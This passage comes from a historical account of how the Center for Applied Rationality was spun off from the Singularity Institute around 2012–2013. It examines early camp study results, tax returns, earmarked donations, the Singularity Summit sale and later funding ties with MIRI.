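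$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{15} + \tfrac{1}{17}} \approx 1$$

That is a very large effect for a few days of classes. A gain that large in happiness would have left the average camper happier than 84% of the control group. A useful but ordinary benefit would most likely have gone undetected.

The positive results have a different weakness. Dan Keys, CFAR's researcher, warned in the *2015 Longitudinal Study* that a small sample and many outcomes make false positives more likely. CFAR didn't say how many outcomes it had tested. If it tested 50 unrelated ones and the camps affected none of them, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one result as strong as p = 0.002, and a 30% chance of one as strong as p = 0.007. The improvements in mood and confidence may be real, but this study alone is weak evidence for them.

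More importantly, the study barely addressed the question Karnofsky had raised. Before the camps, the team had interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored how well they reasoned. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work, so the team didn't repeat the interviews afterward. The published results therefore cover how people felt and lived, but not whether their beliefs had become more accurate.

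CFAR promised in 2013 to put the details on its blog soon. Two years later it still hadn't, and a member of the control group complained. Keys replied that the staff hadn't found the results very informative, and that leaving them unpublished had been a mistake.

Keys's 2015 study followed 135 participants in later workshops. It again found gains in emotional stability and confidence, as well as in happiness and conscientiousness, but none in income or on a test of reasoning. The study had no control group, so some of the participants might have changed just as much without a workshop.

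### Muehlhauser's review

In July 2012, before any of these results were in, Muehlhauser reviewed the strategic plan goal by goal. He called the launch of CFAR "perhaps the single most impressive thing we did this year", because dozens of smaller pieces had to work together. CFAR now had a website and well-reviewed camps, and had recently gained tax-exempt status. He had enjoyed setting CFAR up properly from the start, whereas SI had been "in pretty bad shape" when he arrived and still needed a lot of repair.

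But SI was somewhat behind where he had hoped, largely because it had "poured so much into launching CFAR". It had done little to estimate the current level of AI risk, and he would have liked the money to hire someone for that. Yudkowsky's rationality books were on hold. Still, SI had more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all earlier years combined.

Fundraising was also difficult. One donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders, and others were impatient for SI to move from movement-building to Friendly AI research. Muehlhauser agreed and said he had been fighting for that change since he became director. He promised that Yudkowsky would begin a series of posts in late August on the open problems in Friendly AI, but in late September a reader asked whether it was still coming.

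## Separating the law, the money and the staff

In July 2012, SI told donors that it expected to spin off CFAR later that year. CFAR had already been a legally separate corporation for a year, but its staff still worked under SI, and SI was collecting donations for it.

### The Feynman Foundation

CFAR began legally as a shell called the Feynman Foundation. Its founding documents date from 18 July 2011, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. That was during the Boot Camp and more than five weeks before SI published its plan for a spin-off. The shell took the name Center for Applied Rationality on 10 July 2012. It is unclear whether someone at SI created the shell for the spin-off or SI took over a corporation that friends had set up for something else.

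Sources differ on when CFAR became tax-exempt. The *Timeline* dates the tax authority's approval to 26 July 2011, but in a July 2012 newsletter, MIRI (2012) wrote that CFAR "was recently granted 501c3 status", the usual tax status for US charities.

The tax exemption was probably approved in 2012 and took effect from 26 July 2011. The 2011 date is almost certainly not the day of the decision, because it comes only eight days after the date on the founding documents and the tax authority usually takes months. The *Timeline* also gives that day for the approval of the founding documents. The tax authority's approval letters have a separate line for the "Effective Date of Exemption", as in the *501(c)(3) Determination Letter* of Dallas Makerspace, an unrelated charity. If a charity applies within 27 months of its creation, the exemption normally applies from the day it was created.

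CFAR's first tax return, for 2012, lists three officers: William Ryan as president, Michael Keenan as treasurer and Divia Melwani as secretary. The return, reproduced in Siviq's *Center for Applied Rationality*, shows each of them working zero hours a week for no pay. Melwani had taught at the 2011 minicamp, but the list leaves out everyone who was building CFAR in 2012, including Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch. The *Timeline* lists Galef, Critch and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the co-founders and early figures. The three officers look like placeholders who kept the corporation in existence until the people building CFAR were ready to take it over. Ryan was still signing as president in July 2013, half a year after SI had introduced Salamon as executive director.

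The people running CFAR do appear on its next return, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013. Salamon, Galef and Smith worked full-time for $42,000 each. The secretary, Michael Blume, and the treasurer, Jesse Liptrap, each worked about an hour a week without pay. Liptrap had been SI's non-staff treasurer in July 2012, and Blume helped to fund SI's matching drive that winter. CFAR answered "no" to the form's question about whether it was related to another organization, but that question covers legal control, such as one charity appointing most of another's board, and not shared friends and donors.

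### Gifts earmarked for CFAR

In SI's summer 2012 fundraising drive, four backers promised to match donations up to a total of $150,000. MIRI (2012) named them as Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev and Brandon Reinhart, who had examined SI's tax returns the year before. Donors could earmark a gift for CFAR, and SI would then spend it only on CFAR. SI promised to spend all other gifts only on "Singularity research and outreach".

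Someone who cared only about AI could therefore give to SI without paying for rationality camps. The match also covered gifts earmarked for CFAR, but SI didn't say whether the matching money would go to CFAR too.

The drive reached its target on the evening of 29 July, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). In the newsletter, Luke Muehlhauser thanked donors and wrote that their contributions would "help us finish launching CFAR" and build a larger research team. Under SI's rule, only gifts earmarked for CFAR could help launch it, and SI didn't publish how much donors had earmarked.

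The rule also protected donors less than it seemed to. Suppose SI had already set aside $20,000 of older donations for CFAR, and then received $20,000 in earmarked gifts. SI could spend the new money on CFAR and move the old money to research. That would keep its promise but leave CFAR no better off. SI also didn't explain how it would divide the pay of people who worked on both, such as Muehlhauser.

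One donor gave CFAR $6,000 after attending a minicamp for a week and asking Muehlhauser, Galef and Salamon whether it or SI needed the money more. The donor explained in the comments on *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (Muehlhauser, 2012) that CFAR could help SI in return by recruiting "top talent" for a Friendly AI team and by bringing in more donors and volunteers. The gift is the clearest example from 2012 of a camp producing a donor. Muehlhauser expected less recruiting, at least from SPARC, the camp for gifted high school students. He wrote in the post that SPARC would have no classes on existential risk, but that some students might become interested in Friendly AI "by osmosis".

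### CFAR's first tax return

CFAR's returns for 2012 and 2013 look as if they came from two different organizations:

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | $70,493 | $346,064 |
| Workshop fees | $20,000 | $214,544 |
| Total income | $90,493 | $560,681 |
| Spending | $3,219 | $644,478 |
| Cash at end of year | $87,524 | $33,727 |
| Debts at end of year | $0 | $30,000 |

(The total for 2013 includes $73 from interest and product sales.)

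The shell started 2012 with $250. It spent $3,219 that year, including $1,695 on contractors and $902 on unspecified payroll expenses. The rest went to small items such as $46 in bank charges and $12 for travel.

CFAR can't have run its 2012 program on that. At the prices SI gave, lodging and meals for the three minicamps would have cost about $47,000, assuming 24 people at each. Paying Salamon, Galef and Smith $3,000 a month each for a year would have added $108,000.

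The fees on the return are also too low. At full price, the same three camps would have brought in $67,200, more than three times as much. Scholarships might explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The $20,000 may not have come from the minicamps. In its winter appeal, MIRI (2012) said CFAR had run five workshops in 2012, including SPARC, which was free, and one for entrepreneurs. CFAR also recorded income when the cash arrived, so the figure could include early payments for workshops in 2013.

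It is therefore reasonable to infer, though not documented, that SI's accounts included most of CFAR's costs and fees in 2012. This is consistent with ProPublica's summary of SI's tax returns, in which spending on non-executive salaries rose from $27,083 in 2011 to $188,729 in 2012, then fell to $80,257 in 2013, when CFAR was paying its own staff. CFAR probably does not account for the whole rise, because SI also hired researchers and office staff in 2012.

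CFAR's return suggests that SI spent the earmarked gifts itself instead of passing them on. A charity normally has to attach a list of donors if any one of them, including another charity, gave it $5,000 or more during the year. CFAR ticked the box to indicate that it didn't need to attach one. If that was correct, SI gave CFAR less than $5,000 in 2012, and the minicamp participant's $6,000 must have gone into SI's accounts.

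But whoever filled in the form wasn't very careful. They entered $377 for "travel or entertainment for public officials", an unlikely expense for CFAR, and answered "no" to the question about changes to its governing documents, even though CFAR changed its name that year.

CFAR's two returns and ProPublica's summary show no direct grant or loan from SI to CFAR. CFAR had no debts at the end of 2012, so it would have had to repay any loan by then. A grant is harder to rule out, because the summary has no separate line for grants. SI's full returns should show any grant. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists those returns, along with an accountant's review of the 2012 books.

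### The move and the turn to research

In late September 2012, MIRI still described CFAR as in the process of spinning off and called it "our sponsored organization". The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described CFAR as "now-separate" and about to run its own fundraiser. The practical separation therefore happened in the autumn, before the January 2013 deadline that Muehlhauser had set in July. The fundraiser may explain why CFAR ended the year with so much unspent money.

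Salamon was the most important person to move. She gave up her position as a research fellow at SI to become CFAR's executive director, as MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported. SI wanted the split so that it could concentrate on research, but it lost one of its few researchers. Galef and Smith also joined CFAR's payroll, while Yudkowsky stayed at SI.

SI gave up its other large public program, the Singularity Summit, at the same time. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organization that teaches business leaders about new technology, bought the Summit in a deal that closed in December 2012. Singularity University had first approached SI in late 2011, a few months after SI explained to LessWrong readers why it was keeping the conference. Amy Willey, who organized the Summit, left SI around the time of the sale and moved to Michigan.

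SI didn't announce the sale price of the Summit. ProPublica's summary shows income from asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, and the Summit probably accounts for most of that income. SI put most of the proceeds in a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. It also agreed to change its name as part of the deal, which is why it became MIRI.

With both programs gone, SI announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It said it had spent 12 years mostly on building a movement, and that its community was now large enough that qualified researchers were available "if we can afford to hire them". Its staff now thought they were short of money rather than people, as they had thought in early 2011.

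The camps may have contributed to this change, but SI gave no figures for how many of the available researchers had attended one. Most of the people it named had other connections to SI. The two research fellows it hired in 2012 were Alex Altair, a former visiting fellow, and Kaj Sotala, who lived in Helsinki and had already written papers with SI. In November, Yudkowsky and three others spent a week on a mathematical problem in Friendly AI, mainly to test how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. They estimated their progress was worth one to three papers. One of Yudkowsky's collaborators, Marcello Herreshoff, had worked with SI occasionally since 2007, well before the camps.

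Yudkowsky's series on the open problems in Friendly AI was late. Muehlhauser had wanted it finished before January 2013 so he could use it to show mathematicians that there was real technical work for them to do, but by December Yudkowsky had published 12 posts of an introductory series instead. MIRI's spending fell from $1.31 million in 2012 to about $702,000 in 2013. MIRI was now smaller and ran fewer programs, so research got a larger share of its attention but not necessarily more money.

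### "Entirely from its own funding"

In the January 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that CFAR was now its own charity, "running entirely from its own funding". He wrote in the present tense, and the statement is plausible for that month, when CFAR had $87,524 in the bank, no debts and its own donors. It would have been badly wrong about 2012.

CFAR's funding was thin, though. Its savings would have lasted about seven weeks at the rate it went on to spend in 2013. It employed nine people that year and ran seven four-day workshops. Fees covered a third of its spending and gifts a little more than half. To cover the rest, CFAR used nearly all its savings and borrowed $30,000 from lenders it described as unrelated. Without the loan, it would have finished the year with $3,727, enough for about two days of spending.

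The fees didn't cover the $229,441 that CFAR reported as workshop expenses. But if that figure includes the roughly $50,000 spent on SPARC, the workshops for adults brought in about $35,000 more than their direct costs. That was far too little to pay the staff, whose salaries and benefits came to about $305,000. SI had hoped that rationality training might support itself, but it was a long way from doing so.

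Like SI, CFAR relied heavily on large donors. Over 2012 and 2013 combined, donors who each gave more than about $8,300 provided over 40% of its gifts. The public return doesn't name them, so MIRI could be one of them. Nothing in the accounts suggests that MIRI was paying CFAR's bills in 2013, but CFAR had started with lessons, staff and a reputation that SI had paid to develop.

### Later ties

In July 2015, CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows program, a three-week course with a purpose much closer to SI's original hopes for the camps. When Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, gave CFAR $1,035,000 in 2016, it had doubts about CFAR's management and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years. The possible exception was the Summer Fellows program, which it understood to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". This is the best evidence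 that CFAR widened MIRI's pool of talent, though it is secondhand and doesn't include the number of hires. Because the program was designed for MIRI, it is also weak evidence of whether ordinary rationality workshops produced researchers.

In December 2016, Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety, SI's own cause. Four years earlier, SI had wanted a separate organization partly to avoid confusing people about what it stood for. Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016 and started a project to improve conversations between decision-makers. Salamon, who succeeded her, wrote that Galef's project would "not have opinions on AI".

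The two organizations worked together more closely after that. In February 2018 they held the first of many joint workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, which combined rationality lessons with discussions of forecasting and technical research. CFAR's *Official Records* lists MIRI among its recent funders, "for programs targeting AI Safety researchers", but doesn't give amounts. These programs were much closer to MIRI's own work than the 2012 camps were.

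Open Philanthropy lists seven grants to CFAR totaling $4.3 million, including nearly $2 million for summer programs for students. In 2020, it gave CFAR a $375,000 exit grant for general support, meant to cover about a year of operations. CFAR stopped its workshops that year, during the pandemic.

Salamon has connected the two organizations for most of the time since. MIRI's returns list her as an unpaid board member every year from 2015 to 2024, and CFAR's return for 2021 names her as principal officer (CFAR, 2022).

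CFAR's current mission statement, on Charity Navigator's *Center for Applied Rationality*, covers research into "individual, collective, and artificial cognition", including ways to align machine intelligence. CFAR's reported finances are also much larger than they used to be. In 2024 it took in $6.3 million, spent $10.2 million and ended the year with $23.0 million in assets against $22.5 million in debts. But most of its research is done under the name Lightcone, according to Cause IQ's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*. Lightcone is the team that runs LessWrong, so these totals are a poor guide to how much rationality training CFAR still does.
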